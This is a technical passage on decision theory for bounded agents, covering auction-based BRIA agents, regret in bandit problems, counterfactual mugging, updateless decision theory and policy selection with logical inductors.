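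The first is that it does not overestimate. In the limit, as the number of rounds T grows,

(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward) ≤ 0

The second condition is coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must test that hypothesis infinitely often by taking the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over its tests, must go to minus infinity along the rounds where the agent rejects it.

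An agent therefore cannot keep rejecting a recommendation forever because of what it believes would have happened. In the choice between 5 and 10, a hypothesis that recommends taking the 10 and promises 1 passes every test, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it.

Without promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has the highest average reward per test can prefer worse advice. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number as its reward. Half the lists are {0.2, 0.4} and half are {0.6, 0.9}. One hypothesis always recommends the higher number and the other always recommends the lower. If the agent happens to test the first only on the poor lists and the second only on the good ones, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the agent prefers the second. Promises prevent this mistake because the first hypothesis can promise 0.4 on a poor list and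 0.9 on a good one, and it keeps both promises whenever the agent tests it. Testing at random also removes the bias, but it requires a source of randomness independent of the rewards.

### The pi bet, one condition at a time

Suppose that in round t one option pays the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi. The other pays a guaranteed 0.6 in odd rounds and 0.3 in even rounds. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, it should take the guaranteed payment in odd rounds and the digit in even rounds, for an average of 0.55.

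By itself, the ban on overestimation hardly constrains the agent. An agent that always takes the digit and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1 would satisfy the ban, because its estimates and its rewards would both average ½.

Suppose the agent must also cover a hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The hypothesis's record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After some round, the agent's estimate is therefore always at least the sure payment. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must be at least 0.45, though it could still take the sure payment every time.

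Suppose another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The agent cannot tell in advance which digits will be 0, so it cannot test the hypothesis only in rounds where the digit is 0. The tests earn 0.5 on average, about 0.01 more than promised, and the hypothesis's record rises by that amount per test. The agent must therefore stop rejecting this hypothesis too, and similar ones that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.6 in odd rounds and almost 0.5 in even ones. To earn that much on average, it has to choose correctly in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

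The promises have to be slightly below ½. If a hypothesis promised exactly ½, its record would fluctuate like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses and eventually fall below any given level. The agent could reject the hypothesis only at those moments and still satisfy coverage.

### An option that pays only if the agent refuses it

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the sure ½, and 0 otherwise. No deterministic agent can know the value of both options and take the better one. If it takes the sure ½, the other option is worth 1, so it should have taken that instead. If it takes the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should have taken the ½.

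A BRIA has no difficulty here, because it never needs a value for the option it doesn't take. Whenever it takes the second option, it gets 0. A hypothesis that recommends the sure ½ and promises a reward of ½ is always right, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least ½ in every round. The agent can earn that much on average only by taking the sure ½ in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

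### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis has an account of imaginary currency that starts at 0 and receives a small allowance each round. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives an amount equal to the agent's reward.

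Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over all rounds, but the average amount handed out per round must go to 0. In the paper's example, the ith hypothesis on the list receives 1/(t × i²) in round t.

The auction prevents lasting overestimation because no account can go below 0. The winners' total losses equal the agent's total overestimation, so that overestimation can never exceed the total allowance. With the sample allowance, the total allowance over the first million rounds is about 24, or 0.000024 per round. The auction also deals with the optimizer's curse, since a hypothesis that keeps winning through inflated promises runs out of money.

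Coverage follows from the allowances. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis has too little wealth to bid its full promise, which means its wealth is below 1. It must then have lost nearly all the allowance it had received. Since that allowance grows without limit, the hypothesis's record in such rounds goes to minus infinity. A hypothesis can't remain untested either, because its unspent allowance would eventually be enough to bid any promise in full.

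In the Simplified Adversarial Offer with only two hypotheses, the first on the list recommends the sure ½ and promises ½, and the second recommends the other option and promises 1. The first soon has enough saved to bid ½ every time. The second wins only when it has saved more than ½, and then it loses everything it bid. With the sample allowance, it wins in rounds 5, 34 and 249, and then at intervals that are each about seven times as long as the last. The agent takes the bad option only seven times in the first million rounds, but it never stops completely.

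These tests can do more harm than the tests of traders in a logical inductor. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld pointed out that an inductor can test a new trader by giving it a tiny amount of money, which barely affects the prices, and checking whether that money grows. An agent can test a recommendation only by following it. If a hypothesis recommends a disastrous option and promises a high reward, a BRIA will sometimes take that option.

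The auction is much faster than the known algorithm for logical induction because it only has to run the hypotheses and find the highest bid. Suppose each hypothesis takes at most a constant times t² steps in round t. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some BRIA covering all of them takes at most a constant times t² × q(t) steps, where q must grow without limit but can grow extremely slowly. The agent keeps its running time down by adding hypotheses to the auction gradually.

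The factor q(t) cannot be removed entirely. If the agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, but would reject it whenever the agent's own estimate was below 1. The proof assumes that there are infinitely many rounds in which this estimate is below 1 and the agent has at least two options.

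### Guarantees on average reward

Oesterheld and colleagues generalise the reasoning about the sure payment. Suppose that in each round a fast program can pick out an option and calculate an amount that the option is sure to pay. Then a BRIA's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of those amounts. Nobody can therefore keep extracting money from a BRIA that can always decline and lose nothing.

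A second theorem covers options with pseudorandom payoffs. If a fast program can calculate their mean payoffs, the agent earns at least those means on average. The payoffs must be unpredictable even to the agent, which has slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, the agent might test good advice only in the rounds where that advice would fail. For truly random payoffs, the same result holds with probability 1.

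Like the theorems about logical inductors, these results hold only in the limit, so they cannot be used to decide how to make a single bet on a digit of pi. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a criterion that they can show how to satisfy.

The auction guarantees more than the criterion requires. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list recommends a sure payment of 0.1 and promises 0.1. From round 2 onwards it can always bid 0.1, so the agent's estimate is never below 0.1. Since the total overestimation in a million rounds is at most 24, the agent earns at least 99,975 of the 100,000 it could have earned by taking the sure payment every time.

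### A different safe every round

Suppose in round t the agent may take a guaranteed reward of 0.1 or enter a number into a new safe with 2ᵗ possible numbers. Opening the safe gives a reward of 1. The agent sees the text of the program that checks the numbers but does not receive a list of the possible numbers.

The guarantee of 0.1 still applies even though the number of options doubles each round. The agent tests hypotheses instead of trying the numbers one at a time. If some fast hypothesis finds the right number every time and promises 1, the agent's average reward must approach 1. If a fast hypothesis can open only a quarter of the safes but can identify which ones, it can promise 1 for those and 0 for the rest. The agent then averages at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. If no fast hypothesis does better than guessing, the agent ends up with 0.1.

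Programs with the answers written into them were a problem for bounded optimality. They don't help here in the long run, because a finite program can hold the numbers for only finitely many safes.

How soon the agent benefits from a good hypothesis depends on the hypothesis's place in the list. With the sample allowance, the ith hypothesis has received about (ln t + 0.58)/i² by round t, so its allowance alone can back a promise of 1 only after roughly e^(i²) rounds. It may win sooner, because it only has to outbid its rivals. If the best rival bid is 0.1, the hypothesis can win once by paying about 0.1, receive 1, and then bid close to its full promise.

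| Place in the list | Rounds until the allowance reaches 1 | Rounds until it exceeds a rival bid of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 7 |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁴³ | 12,367 |
| 20 | 3 × 10¹⁷³ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | about 10⁴³⁴³ | about 10⁴³⁴ |

These delays come mostly from the choice of allowance. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) also meets both requirements, and it lets the ith hypothesis back a promise of 1 after about i⁴/4 rounds. The tenth hypothesis needs about 2,600 rounds and the hundredth about 25 million. But this allowance also gives bad hypotheses more money, which raises the bound on total overestimation in the first million rounds from 24 to about 3,300. Oesterheld described the same trade-off to Filan, saying that an agent learns sooner if it funds the right hypothesis early but wastes more rounds if it funds everything generously.

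Even the faster schedule is too slow for a hypothesis far down the list. If the list contains all programs in order of length, a program 100 bits long may be near position 2¹⁰⁰, where it would need more than 10¹¹⁹ rounds to back a promise of 1. The agent now has to search through programs instead of numbers, which is an improvement only if a short program, or one that the designer has put near the top, finds good options.

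### Reward and regret

The usual standard for problems of this kind comes from research on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and sees only the reward of the option it picked. In the version closest to BRIA theory, a set of experts recommends options. The agent's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by always following the best expert, holding fixed the reward each option would have given in each round. A good agent's average regret per round goes to 0.

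In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, no deterministic agent can achieve this if one expert always recommends the sure ½ and another always recommends the other option. An agent that always takes the sure ½ has a regret of ½ per round, because the other option would have paid 1. A deterministic agent can lower its regret to ¼ at best, by taking each option half the time. But its average reward is then ¼, half of what it would get by always taking the sure payment.

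Average regret can go to 0 if the agent chooses at random and the environment cannot predict the result. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that artificial agents can almost always randomise like this in practice. But they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on randomisation, and they argue that minimising regret can be a bad goal even when randomising is possible.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes option 1 with probability p. Option 1 pays ¼ + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets ¾ and has a regret of ¼, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 gets only ¼ but has no regret, because option 1 would have paid the same. Minimising regret therefore also minimises reward in this problem. A deterministic BRIA learns to take option 1, because that option pays ¾ whenever it does.

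A defender of the regret standard could reply that option 2 is better at any given p, which is also the argument for taking both boxes in the original problem. But Oesterheld and colleagues have another example that avoids this dispute. Suppose both options pay ¼ + p/2. The agent's regret is then 0 whatever it does, so an agent that gets ¼ every round meets the standard as well as one that gets ¾.

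BRIAs also make better use of specialists than agents that minimise regret, which generally learn only to match the best single expert. A hypothesis can promise a reward of 0 except on the one kind of problem it handles well, so the agent can follow it on those problems and other hypotheses elsewhere.

### Two agents that learn from each other

When two BRIAs play a game, each agent's rewards depend on what the other does. Suppose each gets ⅔ if both cooperate and ⅓ if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. A player can guarantee itself at least ⅓ by not cooperating. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any two BRIAs each average at least this amount in the limit, provided that their hypotheses include the simplest fixed choices. They also prove a folk theorem, a kind of game theory result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. For any pattern of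 play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, some pair of BRIAs comes as close to it as desired.

The agents can sustain cooperation if both estimate ½ in every round and cooperate in 90 per cent of rounds, which earns them an average of at least 0.6. They use the remaining rounds to test hypotheses that promise more than ½. While one agent tests, the other refuses to cooperate, so the tester never earns more than ⅓. The hypothesis "don't cooperate and get 1" therefore fails every test, and both agents can keep rejecting it. Each agent cares only about the current round, so fear of later retaliation plays no role, unlike in the usual folk theorems for repeated games.

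This result is weak because the tests are rigged. The rejected hypothesis would have earned the promised reward in the 90 per cent of rounds when the other agent was cooperating. The theorem proves that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, not that it is likely. Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, since both always make the same choice. But in his experiments, which used only fairly simple hypotheses, agents generally learned not to cooperate. If the agents differ, a hypothesis may succeed by recommending against cooperation in rounds when the other agent still cooperates.

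### Plans that take several rounds

If a task restarts every ten steps, the agent can plan ahead by treating each run as one round and choosing a whole policy for it. For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggested to Filan that each winning hypothesis should promise the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, and be credited as the rewards arrive. But a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would have to allow for the chance that a worse hypothesis outbids it at step 50.

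The online essay *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers selling whole plans instead. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3, which is 15 after heads and 5 after tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the right to this reward. Suppose also that the owner must sell to anyone who offers more than the original price. A "hyena" waits for the toss, then offers slightly over 10 after heads and nothing after tails. The sensible bidder then receives about 10 or 5, an average of 7.5, so it should bid no more than 7.5. The agent may therefore choose a different action worth only 8.

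If owners don't have to sell, a bidder that starts rich can buy control of the distant future cheaply and use the income to keep others out. Competition would ease the hyena problem, since several bidders that had all seen the coin land heads would push the price towards 15. The problem is worst when only one bidder has the relevant information.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe an auction in which each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. Suppose a task has two steps and only the second earns a reward. A bidder that can complete the second step will pay for the chance to do so, and its payment rewards whichever bidder completed the first. They list as an open question whether such a market gives the best policy a fair chance, as coverage does for single choices. They also concede that trying simple programs blindly is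 inefficient compared with the usual training of neural networks, which calculates which way to adjust each parameter.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar auction with language models. All bidders use the same model but have different written instructions, and bidders whose wealth falls below 0 go bankrupt. A new bidder's bid is set just above the highest competing bid, so it wins the first auction it enters without having to save up an allowance first. Its bid then stays fixed, whereas a hypothesis in BRIA theory can make a new promise for every problem.

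On a set of mathematics problems, a population of bidders limited to short outputs began with 15.9 per cent accuracy. After training, the best run reached 57.0 per cent and the average run reached 43.9 per cent. The same model working alone without the limits scored 51.9 per cent, so the market did not reliably beat it. On questions about company finances, the full system averaged 52.5 per cent and the single agent scored 45.0 per cent.

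Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered on the finance questions. Average accuracy fell to 48.0 per cent without the auction, to 26.0 per cent without the step that replaces bankrupt bidders with corrected versions, and to 33.5 per cent without the step that makes variants of the wealthiest bidders. In this test, generating good candidates mattered more than the method of choosing between them.

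## Choosing one policy for every possible situation

The methods described so far choose an option for the situation the agent is actually in. This can go wrong when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would have done in a different situation. The agent may then do better to choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation it might face, and to choose it as if it did not yet know which situation it was in.

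### Counterfactual mugging with a coin

The standard example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes it as follows. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives the agent $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all of this in advance.

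Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 0. After heads, paying only costs the agent $10, so an agent that maximises expected utility given everything it has learned will refuse. An updateless agent pays, because it acts on the policy that looked best before it learned or computed certain facts.

The prediction does not have to be perfect. If Omega is right with probability r whatever the agent's policy, paying is worth 50r − 5 and refusing is worth 50(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.55.

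Before the toss, many people would want to bind themselves to pay after heads, and a way to do so would be worth almost $45. Once the coin lands heads, paying looks absurd to the same people, since they know that the tails case did not happen. An updateless agent pays without having bound itself. A defender of refusing can answer that a promise may be worth making in advance even though the payment is not worth making later. Arntzenius and colleagues took a similar view of Eve, who they said should bind herself to a finite number of pieces of apple if she can.

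Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace the idea of choosing among policies to the philosopher David Gauthier and to Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory (UDT). They point out that an agent loses nothing by choosing among policies, because "do whatever looks best given the observation" is itself one of the policies.

In some problems, the agent that chooses updatelessly is the one that benefits. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The virus would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent known to refuse never faces the virus. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays ends up $10 poorer because of a case it knows is not real. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls problems like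 the virus "all-upside" and problems like counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". It suggests that all-upside problems allow more objective guarantees, while mixed-upside problems require compromise. In mixed-upside problems, the argument for paying depends on the probabilities the agent started with.

### The same game with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega uses the trillionth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $10. If it is even, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have paid if it had found the digit to be odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit should give each case a probability of ½, so, as with the coin, a policy of paying looks worth $45. Suppose the agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. If it treats logical uncertainty like empirical uncertainty, it should still pay.

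The probability of ½ depends on Omega having picked the digit without regard to whether it was odd. If Omega searched for an odd digit before proposing the game, a policy of paying loses $10 every time.

A harder problem is which earlier beliefs the agent should return to. Before it saw the coin, the agent could have known every relevant mathematical fact and still been unsure of the result. It was unsure about the digit only because it had not finished thinking. Returning to its beliefs from that time may also bring back mistakes that further thinking has corrected.

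### Why the parts of a policy must fit together

Dai's first version of UDT chose an action for one situation at a time. The agent used its original probabilities but did not decide what it would do in other situations. Demski and colleagues show how this can fail. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that it is on its second turn, and presses a button again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

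Suppose the agent thinks it presses red with probability q on its other turn. Pressing green is then worth 10(1 − q) and pressing red is worth 5q, so red looks better if q is above ⅔. An agent that starts with a q that high presses red both times and gets $5, and each choice is correct given the other. Dai fixed the problem in 2010 by having the agent compare whole policies. Green on both turns is worth $10, red on both is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing.

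Demski and colleagues also prove that an agent that chooses a whole policy never strictly prefers one that involves rewriting its own program. They assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting, some policy without it produces the same behaviour and is therefore equally good. The researchers find this result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to decide whether to trust its later choices.

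Their theorem for Dai's first version does involve such trust, but it needs stronger assumptions. One rules out coordination problems like the one with the buttons. Another requires the agent to estimate accurately how good its best later action will be before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move.

### How many policies there are

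Suppose an agent chooses one of two actions at each step and then sees one of two observations. A situation is the sequence of observations so far. A policy for five steps assigns an action to each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, and each situation doubles the number of policies.

| Steps | Situations | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 31 | 2³¹, or about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2¹⁰²³, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |
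| 20 | 1,048,575 | a number with more than 315,000 digits |

Pollock used a similar count to argue against universal plans. But in an ordinary decision tree, the agent can work backwards from the outcomes instead of comparing whole policies, which takes only 1,023 small choices for ten steps. This works because what follows a situation depends only on what the agent does there and afterwards. When Omega is involved, what follows can also depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

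No shortcut for finding the best policy works in every environment. For any policy, there is an environment that gives utility 1 to an agent with that policy and 0 to all others. If an agent can only test policies, each failure rules out only one, so finding the right policy is like guessing a safe's 1,023-bit combination. A complete description of the environment would not necessarily help. In general, it has to cover what happens under each policy, so reading it could take longer than testing them all.

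### Environments where influences add up

Work on UDT in 2024 tried to avoid this difficulty by considering only "locally affine" environments. Suppose the policy may randomise, and let π(s) be the probability that the agent takes action 1 in situation s. An environment is locally affine if, for every situation h, the probability that the next observation is 1 has the form

c + Σ m(s) × π(s)

where the sum runs over all situations s. The constant c and the numbers m(s) may depend on h but not on the policy. The size of m(s) measures how strongly the agent's choice in s influences what happens in h. Raising π(s) by 0.1 always changes the probability by 0.1 × m(s), whatever the agent does elsewhere.

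Counterfactual mugging has this form. The probability of receiving $100 after tails equals the probability that the agent pays after heads, so the influence is 1. An environment that rewards only one policy does not have this form, because the choice in one situation matters only if the choices in all the other situations are right.

Locally affine environments are much easier to describe. The description only has to list, for every pair of situations, how each action in the first affects each observation in the second. For ten steps, this takes 1,023 × 1,023 × 2 × 2 numbers, or about 4 million, compared with more than 10³⁰⁷ policies.

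The total influence on any one situation is also limited, provided that the formula gives a valid probability for every policy. If one policy takes action 1 exactly where m(s) is positive and another takes it exactly where m(s) is negative, their two probabilities differ by the sum of the absolute values of all the m(s). Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this sum is at most 1. At most a hundred situations can therefore have an influence of 0.01 or more on the first observation, however long the agent lives.

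Whether an updateless agent will spend its life carrying out foolish early plans depends partly on how the ordinary consequences of its choices compare with their effects through prediction. Suppose an agent reaches a certain situation with probability 0.001, and its choice there shifts the probability of the first observation by 0.02 because someone predicted that choice. If at most 1 unit of utility is at stake in the situation or after the first observation, the choice can change expected utility by up to 0.001 through its ordinary consequences and by up to 0.02 through the prediction, so the agent should mainly consider the prediction. If it reached the situation with probability 0.1, the ordinary consequences could matter more.

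As a rough rule, concern for the first observation dominates in situations whose influence on it exceeds their probability. The expected number of such situations the agent meets is the sum of their probabilities, which is less than the sum of their influences and so at most 1. The agent could still, in an unlikely course of events, defer to its early beliefs forever. The rule also ignores influences on later observations.

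Even in these environments, the agent may not be able to choose its actions separately. Suppose it can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The probability of each observation is affine, but the expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = ¼, where it equals 0.5625. The value of fighting slightly more often depends on how often the agent already fights.

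One response is to improve the policy in small steps, by working out which action the agent should take slightly more often and then repeating the calculation. This finds the best policy against the monster, and its supporters conjecture that it also does well in large problems. With the two buttons, an agent that starts with an 80 per cent chance of pressing red on each turn moves gradually to pressing red every time, and stays there. An algorithm from 2024 builds on this method and, under strong assumptions, provably finds the best small improvement to any policy. However, simply using a logical inductor for the estimates did not work.

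### No earlier beliefs to return to

The counts above include only observations that come from outside the agent. The agent's choices also depend on the results of its own calculations, which Garrabrant identifies as a separate obstacle for agents that use logical inductors. He adds a random bit to his example in which an agent takes 5 or 10. The agent knows the bit each day, but a powerful predictor does not. The agent gets a thousandth of the number it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets a tenth of the predictor's probability that it would take the 5 if the bit were 0.

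The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. This gives 0.005 in the first case and up to 0.11 in the second, for an average of up to 0.0575. An agent that uses an inductor's current prices learns to take the 10 almost every time and averages about 0.01. It takes the 10 because that gives more when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0. Garrabrant compares the problem to keeping secrets. Someone with nothing to hide may still refuse to answer a question, so that a refusal gives nothing away when she does have a secret.

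A Bayesian agent can solve this by choosing a policy with its prior, the probabilities it had before it learned the bit. The prior already covers every case, because all the agent's later probabilities come from conditioning the prior on what it observes. A logical inductor has no prior in this sense. Its later prices come from trading as proofs arrive, not from conditioning the first day's prices, and Demski and colleagues say those first prices can be "almost anything".

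### Early beliefs choose, later beliefs inform

Demski proposed in 2017 to use an early stage of the inductor in place of a prior. On day n, the agent proceeds in three steps:

1. It runs the inductor only as far as day f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n.
2. It uses those early prices to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list, and chooses the policy with the highest estimate.
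3. It runs the inductor to day n and gives the resulting prices to the chosen policy, which outputs an action.

A policy here is a program that takes a full set of day-n prices as input. If f(n) is log₂ n, on day 1,000,000 the agent uses prices from about day 20 to choose the program, and the program uses prices from day 1,000,000.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, the early prices give an odd digit a probability of about ½, so the agent chooses a program that pays even if the later prices show that the digit is certainly odd. The agent can still use later knowledge where it helps. In the bet between a binary digit of pi and a sure 0.6, suppose the digit is unknown on day f(n) but known by day n. Using the early prices, the agent chooses the program "take the digit if its later price is above 0.6, otherwise take the sure payment", which has an expected value of 0.8.

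The early market may not have prices for sentences about day n itself, because sentences that mention such a large number can be too long for it to include. The agent therefore estimates how well each program does across all the days that share the same early stage. It also explores by occasionally following a random program.

The list of programs keeps growing, so the agent relies on traders to correct the optimizer's curse, as in Demski's sketch. Suppose the chosen program does worse than its estimate by 0.1 on average. A trader's bets must vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot bet against only the program with the highest estimate, but it can bet against every program whose estimate is within, say, 0.05 of the highest. Each bet is conditional on the agent following that program, so only the bet against the chosen program counts. That bet makes a profit, so the overestimate cannot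 last.

The list must grow slowly so that the trader has time to go through the programs near the top. If the list could hold only log₂ n programs on day n, the hundredth program would join on day 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The argument also gives no bound on how badly the agent chooses before the traders make their corrections.

### Where policy selection succeeds and fails

Policy selection handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing time than the agent. Suppose an open box contains 1, and the predictor puts 10 in a closed box if it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take only that box. By the time it acts, the agent can calculate what the predictor did. An agent that simply acts on this knowledge takes both boxes, and the predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty. With policy selection, if f(n) is small enough, the predictor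 can work out which program the agent chose. The agent then does better to choose a program that takes only the closed box, which gets 10. A program that takes both boxes slightly less than 5 per cent of the time gets a little more, almost 10.05 on average.

Policy selection also makes the agent refuse some demands. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent will lose $150 million if a company has a hidden scandal, which has a probability of 0.4 per cent. A researcher who knows the truth asks the agent for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would not. A policy of paying costs 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars on average, while a policy of refusing costs only 0.6 million. Policy selection therefore leads the agent to refuse, even though an agent that has been asked may reason that paying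 would be evidence of no scandal. It also leads to refusal in Demski's own version of the problem.

In a third example, the agent's choice depends on what it knows when it selects a policy. A designer runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it selects its policy before it can infer that it exists, it chooses to plant. If its axioms already describe it as running, it can make that inference before selecting a policy, and it may not plant.

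Policy selection fails at Troll Bridge for every f that keeps growing, because the early stage eventually includes the proof that makes the agent stay off the bridge. Demski also notes that the agent keeps using the program it chose even if further thought would reveal a better one, unless that program itself searches for improvements. He calls the method "a dirty hack", but says it solves more problems than any other he knew of.

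### How early to choose

The agent needs to select its policy at a stage late enough for its beliefs to be sensible but early enough that it has not learned what it should ignore. Suppose an inductor's prices for muggings become sensible at stage 200. With f(n) = √n, the agent reaches that stage on day 40,000. But by day 1,000,000 it selects its policy at stage 1,000, so it refuses to pay in any mugging whose digit the inductor knows by that stage. With f(n) = log₂ n, it is only at stage 20 on day 1,000,000, so it is still uncertain about many more digits, but it will not reach stage 200 until day 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. No choice of f helps with a digit that the inductor learns before its prices become sensible.

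Demski offers no principle for choosing f. Richard Ngo, commenting on the essay, suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use stage f(n) when selecting the policy. Martín Soto, who had tried such arrangements with Demski, replied that extra levels help in some cases, but the decisions made at the earliest stage are still foolish. He called the general problem "fundamentally unsolvable". The agent has to stop the market after it has learned enough but before it has learned too much, and to know when that is, the agent would already need to know which information to use.

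It is hard to see how a universal rule could escape Soto's argument, although the argument is not a theorem. Two problems may look identical at an early stage even though the predictor in one rewards agents that use a certain calculation and the predictor in the other rewards agents that ignore it. A rule could still work well on the problems an agent is likely to meet, and Soto accepts that some choices of f may suit those problems better than others.

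In the discussion of Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the idea that updateless agents should avoid information. He argues that such an agent can learn anything safely because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that the earlier self still has to decide which actions should depend on which facts, and that agents with different priors will decide differently.

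These differences can lead to bad outcomes when agents deal with one another. Suppose two agents get 5 each if both yield and 0 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. An agent that thinks the other will yield with probability p does better by committing to aggression if p is above 0.4, because 8p is then more than 5p + 2(1 − p). If both start with p = 0.5 and commit before thinking further, both get 0. An agent that waited to see the other's commitment would have yielded and got 2, but a rival that expected this could safely commit to aggression.

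Another participant in the discussion would have the agent ignore what it observed when choosing a policy, but always use what it had calculated. The agent would pay in the mugging with a coin and refuse in the one with a digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking. This policy would cost about $45 for each game with a digit, but the participant considers such games rare. Soto doubts that observations and calculations can be sharply distinguished. He also expects some agents to gain an advantage by committing before they calculate, so agents that always use their calculations could still lose to them.

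### Starting from a poor prior

Demski and colleagues hope that a better set of early beliefs would reduce the need to choose the stage so carefully. Their example is a mugging in which the coin may be biased. Every bias is equally likely at first, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the real one. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads on the real toss is 11/12.

In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, so after ten heads the agent should refuse. In the other version, Omega bases the reward on how often the agent would pay across all the practice results it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of which results it saw. An updateless agent with a suitable prior chooses correctly in both versions, because it uses the practice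 tosses only when Omega's prediction takes them into account.

Demski and colleagues want the same behaviour for calculated facts, but they first have to define what the agent observes when it thinks. They define this observation as the agent's whole set of current prices. However, a sentence that lists all those prices is longer than any the market has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction adds rules for such long sentences so that the inductor's updates look like conditioning. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this and a few further requirements would support a good version of UDT.

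A second approach lets the agent change its initial probabilities a little without fully updating on the evidence (LessWrong, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited May 2026). Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a concrete proposal, with an example about an AI system that has to learn what people value. People want either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the system will soon find out which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people want rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they want puppies, so learning what people want and then providing it is worth 95 on average.

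Now suppose that whichever thing people value, they want it just as much in the world where people value the other thing. Always making rainbows is worth ½ × 200 = 100, while providing what people turn out to want is still worth 95. An updateless system therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

Demski's proposal treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they cannot agree, the system follows the policy that an ordinary, updating agent would choose. Otherwise it looks for a policy that leaves no hypothesis worse off than under that default and maximises the product of their gains over it. In the example, the rainbow hypothesis can gain only at the expense of the puppy hypothesis, so the system provides what people turn out to want. However, the method has trouble with such direct opponents because neither can gain without the other losing, so the product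 stays at 0 even when a third hypothesis could benefit. A reader also objected that if people really care equally about both worlds, making rainbows is the right answer. Demski replied that the probabilities may express uncertainty about people's true values, and that he wants a guarantee that holds whatever those values are. He believes the approach would also work for an agent unsure which prior is correct, but he did not work out that case.

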